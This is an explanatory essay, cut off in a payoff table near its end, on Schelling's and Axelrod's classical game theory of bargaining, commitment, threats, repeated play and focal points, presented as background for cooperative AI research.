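# Schelling, Axelrod and the classical theory of cooperation and conflict as background for cooperative AI

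## What problem did Schelling and Axelrod set out to solve?

The classical theory of cooperation and conflict is a body of work, mostly from the 1950s to the 1980s, on how parties who pursue their own interests bargain, coordinate, fight or help one another when no authority can enforce a deal. Three works form its core. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling analysed threats, promises and tacit bargaining, with nuclear deterrence as the main case. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported on computer tournaments in which programs played a simple game of trust against one another. A year later Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton published "The Evolution of Cooperation", which applied the same reasoning to living things in general. Researchers in cooperative AI, the field that uses AI to help people and machines find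 ways to improve their joint welfare, took much of their vocabulary from these works.

Schelling and Axelrod both studied situations in which two parties would gain from some arrangement, or suffer without one. Each party could also gain at the other's expense, and no court would punish cheating. Schelling asked how a party in that position can make its threats and promises believable. Axelrod asked how a party should behave when the two meet repeatedly.

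### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Schelling and Axelrod both used game theory. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number representing how much the player wants that outcome, whether for money, territory, less time in prison or any other reason. Schelling distinguished games of strategy from games of skill and games of chance. In a game of strategy, such as driving through a crowded junction, the best choice depends on what the other players do, which is not true of roulette.

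A payoff matrix fully describes a game between two players with a few moves each. One player (Row) picks a row and the other (Column) picks a column, neither seeing the other's choice. The cell where the row and column meet gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. A cell in the payoff table is an equilibrium if Row would do no better elsewhere in the same column and Column would do no better elsewhere in the same row. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Roger Myerson (2009) gives the basic reason for caring about equilibria. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would prefer to do something else, and the prediction would fail because people believed it.

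That argument does not show that an equilibrium is good for anyone, and it provides no way to choose among equilibria when a game has several.

### Partners and opponents at once

Game theory had its early successes in zero-sum games such as chess, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Schelling treated these as a limiting case and used Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty to illustrate other kinds of game. The two men are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win whenever they choose the same station, whichever it is, their interests coincide, but each still has to guess which station the other will choose. In Schelling's third version, both win only by meeting,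 but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at another.

This last version is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. On a graph with one player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical, the outcomes of a game of pure conflict all lie on a falling line, and those of a game of pure common interest all lie on a rising one. In a mixed-motive game, a rising line joins at least one pair of outcomes and a falling line joins at least one other pair. Schelling complained that English had no good word for two people in this relation, since "partner" leaves out the conflict and "opponent" leaves out the common interest.

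Strikes, price wars, haggling, traffic and most actual wars combine conflict with common interest. A union, for example, gains little if it bankrupts the employer. This may seem obvious, and Schelling thought it was until he was visited by John Strachey, a prominent Marxist economist of the 1930s who had later been a British defence minister. Strachey knew that enemies could have common interests, but he had thought of the conflict and the common interest as separate things. Schelling writes in the 1980 preface to *The Strategy of Conflict* that the book made Strachey see that they could be aspects of a single structure. A payoff matrix makes this easy to see, because the same move affects both how much there is to share and who gets it.

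### Three small games

Most of the later argument runs on three games with two players and two moves each. Something different goes wrong in each.

The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. By the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, devised it and in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story, for an audience of psychologists. Two prisoners sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each of them leniency for testifying against the other. Staying silent is "cooperating" with one's accomplice and confessing is "defecting". With the payoffs that Axelrod made standard:

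| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are called the temptation (T = 5) for defecting against a cooperator, the reward (R = 3) for mutual cooperation, the punishment (P = 1) for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff (S = 0) for cooperating against a defector. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row therefore does better by defecting whatever Column does, and the same reasoning applies to Column. They end up with 1 each, although mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0.

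Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce this trap. When the game repeats, theorists usually also require that 2R > T + S. Without that condition, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. Here, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. If T were 7, taking turns would average 3.5 and steady cooperation would no longer be the pair's best option.

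Some theorists regard the Prisoner's Dilemma as the wrong model of cooperation altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection, which the economists Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore have pressed: in a true Prisoner's Dilemma cooperation is not an equilibrium, so the "problem" of how rational players could reach it has no solution. A better model might be a game in which cooperation is hard but possible. The usual candidate is the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can slip away and catch a hare alone. Myerson recasts it as two people deciding how to approach each other:

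| | Column friendly | Column aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Row friendly | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| Row aggressive | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

Nobody has a reason to exploit a friendly partner, because being friendly in return yields 50 and being aggressive yields only 40. But a person who expects aggression does best to be aggressive, getting 20 instead of 0. So mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both equilibria (there is a third in which both players randomise), and mutual aggression is worse for everybody. Myerson imagines two islands with the same resources and equally rational people, where custom has settled on friendliness on one island and on aggression on the other. An inhabitant of the aggressive island who acts friendly falls from 20 to 0, so only a change in what everyone expects of everyone else would help.

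Being friendly is the better choice only if the chance that the other player is friendly exceeds two-thirds. A player who thinks the two moves equally likely would earn 25 on average by being friendly and 30 by being aggressive. Game theorists therefore call the aggressive equilibrium "risk-dominant". Schelling thought the better outcome, mutual friendliness, was more likely in such games, provided that the players were rational, made no slips and had no doubts about each other's payoffs. Myerson objects to building into the theory a rule that players reach the better outcome, because theorists would then overlook communities stuck in the worse one. The two views are compatible, but Schelling's conditions are hard for real people to meet, and with these payoffs a moderate doubt about the other player is enough to make a player aggressive.

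Chicken takes its name from the dare in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper for the economics prize that the two men shared that year, the players are two countries that both claim a patch of territory. Each can mobilise its army or refrain. The Academy gives only a ranking of the outcomes, which the four numbers of the Prisoner's Dilemma happen to fit:

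| | Column refrains | Column mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| Row refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Row mobilises | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A country that mobilises alone takes all the land without a fight. If both mobilise, war is likely, and war is the worst outcome for both. So each country does best to mobilise if the other refrains and to back down if the other mobilises. This gives two equilibria, in each of which one country wins and the other loses, and each country prefers the one it wins. Sharing the land at 3 each is not an equilibrium, since either country could get 5 by mobilising.

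If the countries have no way to settle who should yield, there remains an equilibrium in which each mobilises with probability p. Mobilising earns 5(1 − p) on average, and refraining earns p + 3(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 2/3, so both countries mobilise in four cases out of nine. If the loser's payoff rises from 1 to 2, the same calculation gives p = 1/2, and both mobilise in only one case out of four. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes that the way to reduce the risk of war is to improve the loser's lot as well as to limit the winner's gain.

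Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in the order of its two lowest payoffs. If a government finds it more humiliating to give way than to fight, 1 and 0 change places and the quarrel over territory becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. An adviser therefore needs to know which game is being played, because being visibly unable to back down can help in Chicken but not in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the opponent would defect anyway.

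### Schelling and the missing theory of threats

Game theorists of the 1950s had little to offer on any of this. John von Neumann, who founded the subject in 1928, had described games in three ways: as a sequence of moves, as a matrix of complete strategies, and, most simply, as a list of the total that each possible coalition of players could guarantee itself. Myerson recounts that most theorists worked with the coalition lists and made limited use of Nash's equilibrium. The lists are mathematically convenient, but they assume that players can make binding agreements, and they leave out the things Schelling cared about, which were who moves first, who knows what, and whether anyone will keep their word.

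Schelling came to these problems through practical experience. In graduate school he read reviews of von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's treatise on games, though not the book itself, and had the idea that a bargainer may gain power by binding himself. He recalled in 1993, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he then spent five years on foreign-aid and military negotiations for the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe, and continually saw the idea at work. He wrote it up after moving to Yale in 1953, and turned to nuclear strategy after the first essays were published.

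When Schelling took up the subject, deterrence had been the keystone of American strategy for about a dozen years, but he found almost no theory of it. He wrote that the scientific literature on deterrence did not begin to compare with the literature on smog. Soldiers study how to apply force, but deterrence depends on threatening force without using it. A threat to retaliate works only if the enemy expects the threatener to carry it out. Once the attack has come, though, retaliating would leave the threatener worse off and undo none of the damage, so the enemy has reason to doubt the threat. The enemy must also believe a promise that it won't be struck if it complies, because otherwise the threat gives it no reason to comply. Schelling saw the same structure in criminal law, gang wars and bringing up small children, and proposed calling the subject "the theory of precarious partnership or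 the theory of incomplete antagonism".

Schelling's readers included two of the theorists who remade game theory in the following decade. In a 1961 footnote replying to Schelling's criticism, John Harsanyi promised to extend his theory of bargaining to games without binding agreements. In 1967–68 he published a way to analyse games whose players do not know one another's preferences. Reinhard Selten observed in 1964 that the coalition approach had assumed away problems of commitment. The following year he introduced subgame perfection, which accepts an equilibrium only if the players' strategies would still be an equilibrium from every point that play might reach. This rules out threats that nobody would have a reason to carry out when the time came.

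Myerson concludes from such passages that Schelling's book had a decisive influence on modern game theory. But in the 1980 preface, Schelling wrote that he had been mistaken to hope he could turn game theory towards practical problems, because the theorists had mostly stayed "at the mathematical frontier". Both may be right. Harsanyi and Selten acknowledged their debt to Schelling in print, so his influence on the mathematics is hard to dispute, but he had hoped for work that policymakers would use.

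### Axelrod and the repeated game

Schelling observed in 1956 that many agreements hold only because cheating today would destroy the chance of valuable agreements later, an idea that leads directly to Axelrod's work. The mathematician Robert Aumann made the idea precise in 1959 by proving that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria in an endlessly repeated game, including steady cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This result is encouraging, but because so many outcomes can be equilibria, a player can't use it to decide what to do on the first move against a stranger, or after the stranger has defected.

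Axelrod (1992) recalls in *Citation Classic Commentary* that he came to game theory out of concern about nuclear war. The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma seemed to him to capture the tension between what is good for one party and what is good for all. Many people had proposed strategies for playing it well, but he had no way to compare them. His interest in artificial intelligence had led him to read about computer chess tournaments, where programmers settled whose program was better by having the programs play each other. He borrowed this method and invited experts to submit strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma as computer programs. The simplest entry, tit for tat, won.

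Axelrod suspected that the result was relevant to biology and invited Hamilton to work on it with him. Hamilton was already famous for explaining in 1964 that natural selection can favour an animal that makes sacrifices for its relatives because they carry many of the same genes. Help between unrelated animals was harder to explain. An animal that makes sacrifices for a stranger should leave fewer offspring than one that accepts such help and gives none. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma with offspring as the payoffs. The animals don't have to reason, since strategies that produce more offspring become more common in the next generation.

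## How can giving up options strengthen a bargainer?

A buyer and a seller both gain from a sale at any price between the least the seller would take and the most the buyer would pay, but they still have to settle on one. Schelling analyzed this problem in "An Essay on Bargaining", published in 1956 and reprinted as the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He observed that if the two know each other's limits, no price in the range is an obvious place to stop. At any price, at least one of them would have conceded more rather than lose the sale, and the other knows it. The buyer raises his offer only if he expects the seller to hold out, and she holds out only if she expects him to raise it.

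Schelling looked to bargainers' tactics to explain how they reach a price. He was most interested in the tactic of voluntarily and irreversibly giving up some of one's own freedom of choice. He thought that wealth, strength or intelligence often puts a bargainer at a disadvantage. For example, a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A government too weak to collect its taxes may receive aid that donors would deny to one in control of its own resources.

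### The house and the bet

Schelling's main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Saying that he won't go higher doesn't help, because the seller knows that he would. He could make the statement true by moving his business away from the neighbourhood, so that the house was worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would gain nothing from the lower price. Instead, he makes an irrevocable, legally enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000.

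Before the bet, the buyer gains $20,000 − p by buying at price p, so he is better off buying at any price below $20,000. After the bet, paying more than $16,000 also costs him the $5,000 forfeit, which reduces his gain to $15,000 − p. He would lose $1,001 by paying $16,001, while walking away costs him nothing. At exactly $16,000 he owes no forfeit and gains $4,000. The seller can work this out too, and if she would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, she sells. If the forfeit were only $3,000, the buyer would still gain from any price below $17,000, and the seller could hold out for nearly that much.

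The buyer has changed his own incentives instead of bluffing about them, so his claim is true, which makes it easier to prove.

Schelling raised several objections to his own example. The seller might refuse out of spite. She might also go to the person who took the other side of the bet. He collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. Once he agrees, the haggling starts again. The bet is a weak commitment because the forfeit only transfers money, and people can renegotiate a transfer. Betting with a large number of people would help, since the seller would have the expense of tracking them all down.

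The seller can also commit herself. Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever first names a price and says these words wins, because the other person can only accept or refuse. If they bargain by post and a letter binds its writer once signed, each may sign before the other's letter arrives. They are then committed to incompatible demands, and there is no sale.

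Suppose the seller would take as little as $15,000. If neither side commits and they meet at $17,500, each gains $2,500. If only the buyer commits, to $16,000, he gains $4,000 and she gains $1,000. If only the seller commits, to $19,000, the gains are reversed. If both commit, neither gains anything. These payoffs have the same ranking as those in Chicken, so the power to commit turns bargaining over the price into a race to commit first. Computer programs that can bind themselves by their own code can enter the same race. Someone who can't receive letters has an advantage, provided that the other side knows it, because he can't be deterred by news of a rival commitment.

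Economists took a long time to model these ideas. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, note that a 1992 survey described Schelling's view of bargaining as largely unexplored in formal terms, which they say is no longer true. A later finding supports his worry about letters that cross. Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, reviewed the models published since 2000 and concluded that when commitments are costly and may fail, some waste may be unavoidable, even if the bargainers know each other's payoffs.

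### Commitments, threats, promises and warnings

The buyer's bet fixes what he will do whatever the seller does. In his chapter on strategic moves, Schelling distinguished this kind of unconditional commitment from a threat, which fixes how someone will respond to the other side's move. He called such a statement a threat only if the speaker would prefer not to carry it out when the time came, and a warning if the speaker would do it anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is warning him, but one who says he will shoot is threatening him. A promise commits someone to a response that the other side welcomes and that he might otherwise be tempted not to make.

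The territorial game of Chicken from the previous section illustrates the differences. Each country gets 3 if both refrain and 0 if both mobilise. If only one mobilises, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. Suppose that Column moves first and Row replies, since a threat is useful only if the other side has yet to choose.

| What Row has bound itself to do | Column gets by refraining | Column gets by mobilising | Result (Row, Column) |
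|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5 | 1, 5 |
| Mobilise in any case (commitment) | 1 | 0 | 5, 1 |
| Mobilise if Column mobilises (threat) | 1 | 0 | 5, 1 |
| Refrain if Column refrains (promise) | 3 | 5 | 1, 5 |
| Mobilise if Column does, refrain if it refrains (threat with promise) | 3 | 0 | 3, 3 |

If Row has bound itself to nothing, Column mobilises, knowing that Row will then prefer 1 to 0 and back down. With either the commitment or the threat, Column backs down and Row mobilises. The two have the same effect in Chicken because Row would mobilise against a passive Column anyway. A promise alone achieves nothing, since Column still does best by mobilising, but adding the promise to the threat gives the peaceful outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses this combination as its simple model of deterrence, in which one country binds itself to mobilise if and only if the other does.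 But Row gets 3 from the combination and 5 from the threat alone, so it has a reason to add the promise only if it values something besides the territory or fears that Column will commit too. The table omits warnings because a warning doesn't change anyone's incentives and can only correct a mistaken belief about them.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the promise matters. Suppose again that Column moves first. Row would answer defection with defection anyway, since 1 is better than 0, so announcing this is only a warning. Row would also answer cooperation with defection, so Column defects. If Row can bind itself to answer cooperation with cooperation, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Row gives up its chance of 5 and gets 3 instead of 1.

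People often lack the means to make such a promise. Schelling pointed out that the "right" to be sued, though it sounds like a burden, gives a corporation the power to borrow and sign contracts. In another of his examples, a kidnapper would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will inform on him. Both would gain if the victim could bind himself to silence. Schelling suggested that the victim might do something disgraceful in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other.

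Schelling also disagreed with the leading textbook of the day, in which R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa said that a threat was plausible only if it would hurt its target more than the person making it. Schelling replied that once the target believes a threat, only the target's own payoffs matter. In the table, Column gives way because 1 is better than 0, and would do so even if a war hurt Row a hundred times as much. Schelling quoted an old history of India on the Bhats and Charans, bards in Gujarat whom people held sacred and who escorted bullion through dangerous country. If anyone approached the treasure, the bard announced that he would gash his own limbs and, if that failed, stab himself in the heart. Few people wanted to be responsible for a bard's death, and the bards were known to keep their word.

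Schelling's argument is sound if nobody makes mistakes. He conceded that if the other side might ignore a threat through error or misunderstanding, it matters how much damage carrying it out would do. That is one reason to make threats that create only a risk of disaster.

### What makes a commitment hold

A commitment works only through the other side's beliefs, so the other side has to see and understand it. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But as Schelling noted, it had not fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had raised or cut a country's aid. He advised tying threats to visible acts, such as carrying a weapon, even where the real concern is its use. He also advised leaving little room for judgement, because once a threat has failed,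 both sides would rather avoid the punishment and will use any loophole.

A commitment must also be hard to undo, although this can be a matter of degree. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) analysed a game in which two bargainers each claim a share of a cake and can later retreat from their claims, but incur a penalty for doing so. Under certain assumptions the game has a single equilibrium, in which a bargainer gets a larger share the more steeply her penalty rises with the size of her retreat.

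Enforceable bets are rare in practice. One substitute Schelling described is bargaining through an agent. If a board of directors authorises its agent to pay $16,000 and will not be able to meet again for months, the agent cannot offer more. American diplomats are similarly bound when a law limits what they may concede and Congress will not return in time to change it. An agent may also have different incentives from the person he represents. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist can, because it must protect its reputation for the next accident. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sees the same logic in independent central banks. Firms and unions set prices and wages according to the monetary policy they expect, so voters may do better with a banker whose preferences differ from their own than with a politician who always acts in their current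 interest.

A bargainer can also stake their reputation on a demand. Union leaders who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may tell their members that any competent negotiator would get close to $2. They then risk their jobs by settling for less, and management knows this. The tactic requires publicity, because a secret concession doesn't damage the leaders' reputation, so an employer may insist on secret talks. The commitment is also easier to believe if it rests on a principle. A union would struggle to convince anyone that it will never accept less than $2.0714, but it can stand firm on a cost-of-living formula that happens to produce that figure.

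When a bargainer has made a commitment, the other side can help him out of it as well as resist it. Schelling recommended finding an interpretation of the commitment that lets him concede and still claim to have kept his word. Conceding harms him less if it looks less like a surrender.

Where no one can enforce a large promise, the parties can split it into small ones. Schelling imagined two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Whoever gives first risks being cheated, so neither gives. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment, and each has a reason to continue because cheating would end the series. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that economists needed more than forty years to work out the formal argument. Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas showed in 2002 that two players who alternate can often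 contribute much more than players who contribute only once, although they reach the ideal amount only under strong extra assumptions. A coral reef fish called the black hamlet does something similar. Each fish produces both eggs and sperm, but the eggs take more resources to produce. A mating pair takes turns laying a few eggs and fertilising the partner's, so a fish that swims off after fertilising the first batch loses the chance to fertilise the rest.

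### Selten's test of credibility

The Nash equilibrium is a poor tool for telling a believable threat from an empty one. The tree below shows the territorial dispute again, with Column moving first and Row's payoff listed first:

```
Column refrains  ----> Row refrains    3, 3
                 ----> Row mobilises   5, 1

Column mobilises ----> Row refrains    1, 5
                 ----> Row mobilises   0, 0
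```

Suppose that Row's strategy is to mobilise whatever happens and that Column refrains. This is a Nash equilibrium, because Column would drop from 1 to 0 by mobilising and Row is already getting 5. But the equilibrium depends on what Row would do on a branch that play never reaches. If Column did mobilise, Row would back down, because backing down would give it 1 and mobilising would give it 0.

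Selten's remedy, subgame perfection, applies the equilibrium test at every point in the tree, whether or not play reaches it. In a small tree, this can be done by working backwards from the end. Row would mobilise if Column showed restraint and refrain if Column mobilised. Column can foresee this, so it expects a payoff of 1 from restraint and 5 from mobilising, and it mobilises. Only this equilibrium passes the test, which rules out Row's threat.

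Suppose Row now has an earlier move. Before Column chooses, Row's government publicly stakes its prestige on not giving way, which lowers its payoff from giving way by 2, from 1 to −1. Fighting, at 0, is now better for Row. Working backwards again, Column expects mobilisation to lead to war, so it settles for 1. Row gets 5 and never incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would have worked, just as any forfeit above $4,000 would have worked for the buyer of the house.

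Selten's test confirms Schelling's main point. It rules out the bare declarations that Schelling said an opponent would ignore, and allows threats backed by a real change in incentives. It also shows that a commitment must be irreversible to work. If Row could quietly cancel the penalty after Column had mobilised, the game tree would need another branch, and the commitment would fail, just as the bet fails when the seller buys off the third party.

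Promises backed by reputation can also fail the test, as an example from Myerson shows. Two players first play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which turning aggressive against a friendly partner gains a player 20. One of them promises to be friendly in a second round if the other is friendly in the first. If the second round is the same game and nothing follows it, the promise is not credible, because aggression will be the better choice then whatever happened in the first round. If the second round is instead the stag hunt of the previous section, the players can expect its good equilibrium (50 each) after a friendly first round and its bad one (20 each) otherwise. Aggression in the first round would then gain a player 20 but lose 30 in the second. A player can therefore credibly pledge their reputation when the relationship can continue in a good way or a bad one and both are equilibria.

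In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten wrote that he had used the word "perfect" prematurely, because his earlier definition still had difficulties with the parts of a game that play does not reach. His new concept also requires strategies to remain optimal when players make mistakes with a tiny probability. Other theorists have dropped the assumption that all players are known to be rational. If there is a small chance that a bargainer is the stubborn type who never gives way, an ordinary bargainer can gain by imitating that type. This resembles Schelling's example of the man with the bloodshot eyes, who needs no bet or third party.

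### Evidence from history and the laboratory

History offers many examples of bargainers who gave up options, but they are hard to use as evidence because, as Schelling warned, an observer can seldom tell whether someone used the tactic deliberately, by instinct or by accident. The failures are somewhat easier to interpret. In the 1950s the United States threatened to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Slantchev (2005) recounts in *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* that the French did not believe the Americans would risk a nuclear war for Paris, and eventually built their own nuclear weapons. Even a firm public stand can give way to gradual pressure. In June 1945 French troops occupied a province in northern Italy and announced that they would treat any attempt by their allies to remove them as a hostile act. They withdrew, and Schelling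 thought the allies had succeeded by applying pressure that grew with time, much as a landlord can remove tenants by shutting off the utilities.

Schelling and Slantchev disagree about how large a commitment has to be. Schelling thought that even a token force could strengthen a commitment if it could not escape, because its government would then find it hard to stay out of the fight. In *Military Threats*, Slantchev argues from a series of formal models and historical cases that token deployments are unlikely to work and that a threatening state may need to mobilise more force than the issue seems to deserve. Schelling's trapped soldiers make it more likely that their country will fight, but Slantchev adds that an opponent must also expect to do badly in the fighting. If he is right, a state that ties its hands still needs substantial military strength.

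Experimenters can control who is able to commit and what it costs. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Jena divide 12 euros in pairs, with a new partner in each of 16 rounds. One player proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. A rejection left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. If both care only about money, the responder accepts anything and the proposer keeps all 12. In a second version, the responder could first commit, in view of the proposer, to rejecting any offer below an amount she chose. Under the same assumption, she should demand 10, leaving the proposer the 2 he would get from a rejection.

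No responder did. When they could commit, responders demanded about 6.4 euros on average, well above the least they were willing to accept in the ordinary game, but most demands clustered around half. In the late rounds almost every pair reached agreement, and since no agreement could give a responder less than she had committed to, the commitments evidently won concessions. Proposers in the ordinary game used their advantage more greedily, and seven tried to keep 10 euros or more. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities best explain the responders' restraint. Either motive would limit Schelling's tactic, because a bargainer who commits to too greedy a demand may provoke the spite he mentioned in passing.

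People also seem reluctant to bind themselves firmly when the choice is theirs. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, let responders choose both a minimum demand and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Fewer than 40 per cent chose a penalty large enough to make the demand fully credible, although proposers tended to offer more to those who did. Bargaining through a delegate also appears to help. Chlaß and Miettinen cite a 2001 experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy in which a bargainer in either role, proposer or responder, benefited from sending a delegate whose incentives the other side could see.

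In these experiments both players knew how much there was to divide. Commitment is riskier when a bargainer has to guess the other side's limit, since he may bind himself to a demand that the other cannot meet. *To Commit or not to Commit* (2014) describes a model by Kai Konrad and Marcel Thum in which two parties negotiate over a shared project and each knows only its own costs. In this model, agreement is less likely when one side can commit.

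The power to make a promise, by contrast, can prevent a fight. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) set up a two-stage game in which one side grows stronger between the stages. The declining side has a reason to fight early because it expects worse terms later. They observed fewer preventive wars when the rising side could commit itself.

Chlaß and Miettinen also tested what happens when both sides can commit at the same time, as in Schelling's crossed letters. The proposer gains nothing by committing, since he can wait for the responder's demand and then match it. Proposers committed anyway, which could have led to stalemates, but after some practice nearly all pairs reached agreement because both players usually committed to an equal split.

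## How do players coordinate without talking?

When both players in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment committed at the same time, most demanded half without having discussed it. Many other divisions would have been equilibria. Schelling explained such agreements in the third chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. Players look for an outcome that stands out, because each can expect the other to notice it and think the same way. He called such an outcome a focal point, and many people now call it a Schelling point.

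Schelling began with people who want the same thing. In one example, a husband and wife lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Asking himself where she would go doesn't help the husband, because she will go where she expects him to go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go, and so on. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. The lost-and-found counter might work if the store has only one.

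### Heads, tails and Grand Central

Schelling tried puzzles like this on what he called an "unscientific sample" of respondents. In each puzzle below, people succeeded if they gave the same answer as the others.

| Puzzle | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left | 24 of 41 |
| Divide $100 into piles A and B | $50 in each | 36 of 41 |
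| Write any positive number | 1 | About two-fifths |
| Find a fellow parachutist, using a map | The bridge | 7 of 8 |
| Meet someone in New York City | Grand Central Station, at the information booth | An absolute majority |

Nearly everyone who had to guess a time for the New York meeting chose noon. Those who chose Grand Central as the place may have done so partly because they lived in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains run into that station.

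These answers match more often than chance would predict. If 36 of 42 people say heads and 6 say tails, two people drawn at random from the group match with probability (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41), or about 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if they tossed coins. In the grid, two people would both pick the upper left square about 34 per cent of the time, whereas random ticks would match 6 per cent of the time.

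A good focal point has to be unique as well as prominent. Schelling found that people went to the crossroads when a map had many houses and one crossroads, and that most went to the house when a map had one house and many crossroads. On one map of the second kind, all eleven people who chose the house met, while the four who chose a crossroads each went to a different one. Logic helps a player see that three identical houses are a bad choice, but the player first has to think of houses as a possible meeting place. Schelling suspected that poets might be better than logicians at thinking of such possibilities.

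### Why the payoffs cannot pick the answer

In the heads-or-tails puzzle, matching on heads has the same payoff as matching on tails, so a theory that considers only payoffs gives players no reason to prefer one over the other. At best, they can choose at random, and they will then fail to match half the time. Schelling's respondents did better by relying on the custom of saying "heads" first, which a payoff matrix leaves out.

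Some games have an equilibrium that differs from the others in its payoffs. Harsanyi and Selten worked for years on a rule that would use such differences to select a single equilibrium in every game, and published it in 1988. Myerson recounts that Schelling had already objected to the project in 1960, arguing that any theorist could regard his own selection rule as self-enforcing. Players who all accepted the rule would have reason to follow it, but the same would be true of many other rules. On this view, a theory of rational choice can itself become a focal point if all the players know it.

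### When the players want different outcomes

If the parachutists dislike walking, each would prefer to meet nearby, but they can't argue about it, so whoever landed closer to the bridge gets the shorter walk. In one of Schelling's variants, player A knew where B had landed, but B did not know where A was, and both knew this. Most of the B's stayed where they were, and nearly all the A's walked the whole way.

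He also changed the prizes for heads and tails. If both players chose heads, A got $3 and B got $2, and if both chose tails, the prizes were reversed. Sixteen of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads. If they were paired at random, they would match 58 per cent of the time, and the A's would average about $1.66 and the B's about $1.25. Each player would also average $1.25 if both tossed coins, so the focal point made the pair better off, but almost all of the gain went to the player it favoured. Heads was still the better choice for a B, because against those A's it was worth $1.45 on average and tails only 82 cents.

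An equal split was a much stronger focal point. When two people each wrote down a claim to part of $100 and got nothing if their claims totaled more than $100, 36 of 40 claimed $50. But a few extra words could move the focal point. Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax bill without communicating. This is the same problem as dividing a $25 refund, and nothing in the rules made incomes relevant, but 12 of 16 respondents proposed that the richer person pay $15 and the poorer one $10. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people proposed an equal split.

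Schelling thought that focal points also influence bargainers who can talk. The buyer and seller of the house in the previous section, for example, need some reason to stop at one price instead of another. A bargainer who retreats from demanding 60 per cent to demanding 50 can plausibly refuse to go further, but if he retreats to 49 he looks as if he will keep retreating. Similarly, an army that falls back to a river can expect the enemy to believe it will make a stand there. The countries funding UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, considered various formulas for their contributions and settled on 1 per cent of gross national product.

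If Schelling is right, bargainers use much of their skill before the talks begin. For example, a committee sharing out "taxes" will think of different precedents from one sharing out "dues". However, his evidence for this part of the argument is indirect. People answering the questionnaires could find a conspicuous outcome when they had to, and bargainers in the past have often settled on one, but they may have done so because it was fair or reflected their relative strength. Schelling acknowledged that neither kind of evidence would be convincing alone, but thought that together they made a strong case.

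### Property, justice and leadership

Myerson uses the same idea to explain institutions. In his example, two people stand near an asset worth 99 to either of them, and each can claim it or defer. If both claim it, they fight, each loses 1, and neither gets the asset.

| | Column claims | Column defers |
|---|---|---|
| Row claims | −1, −1 | 99, 0 |
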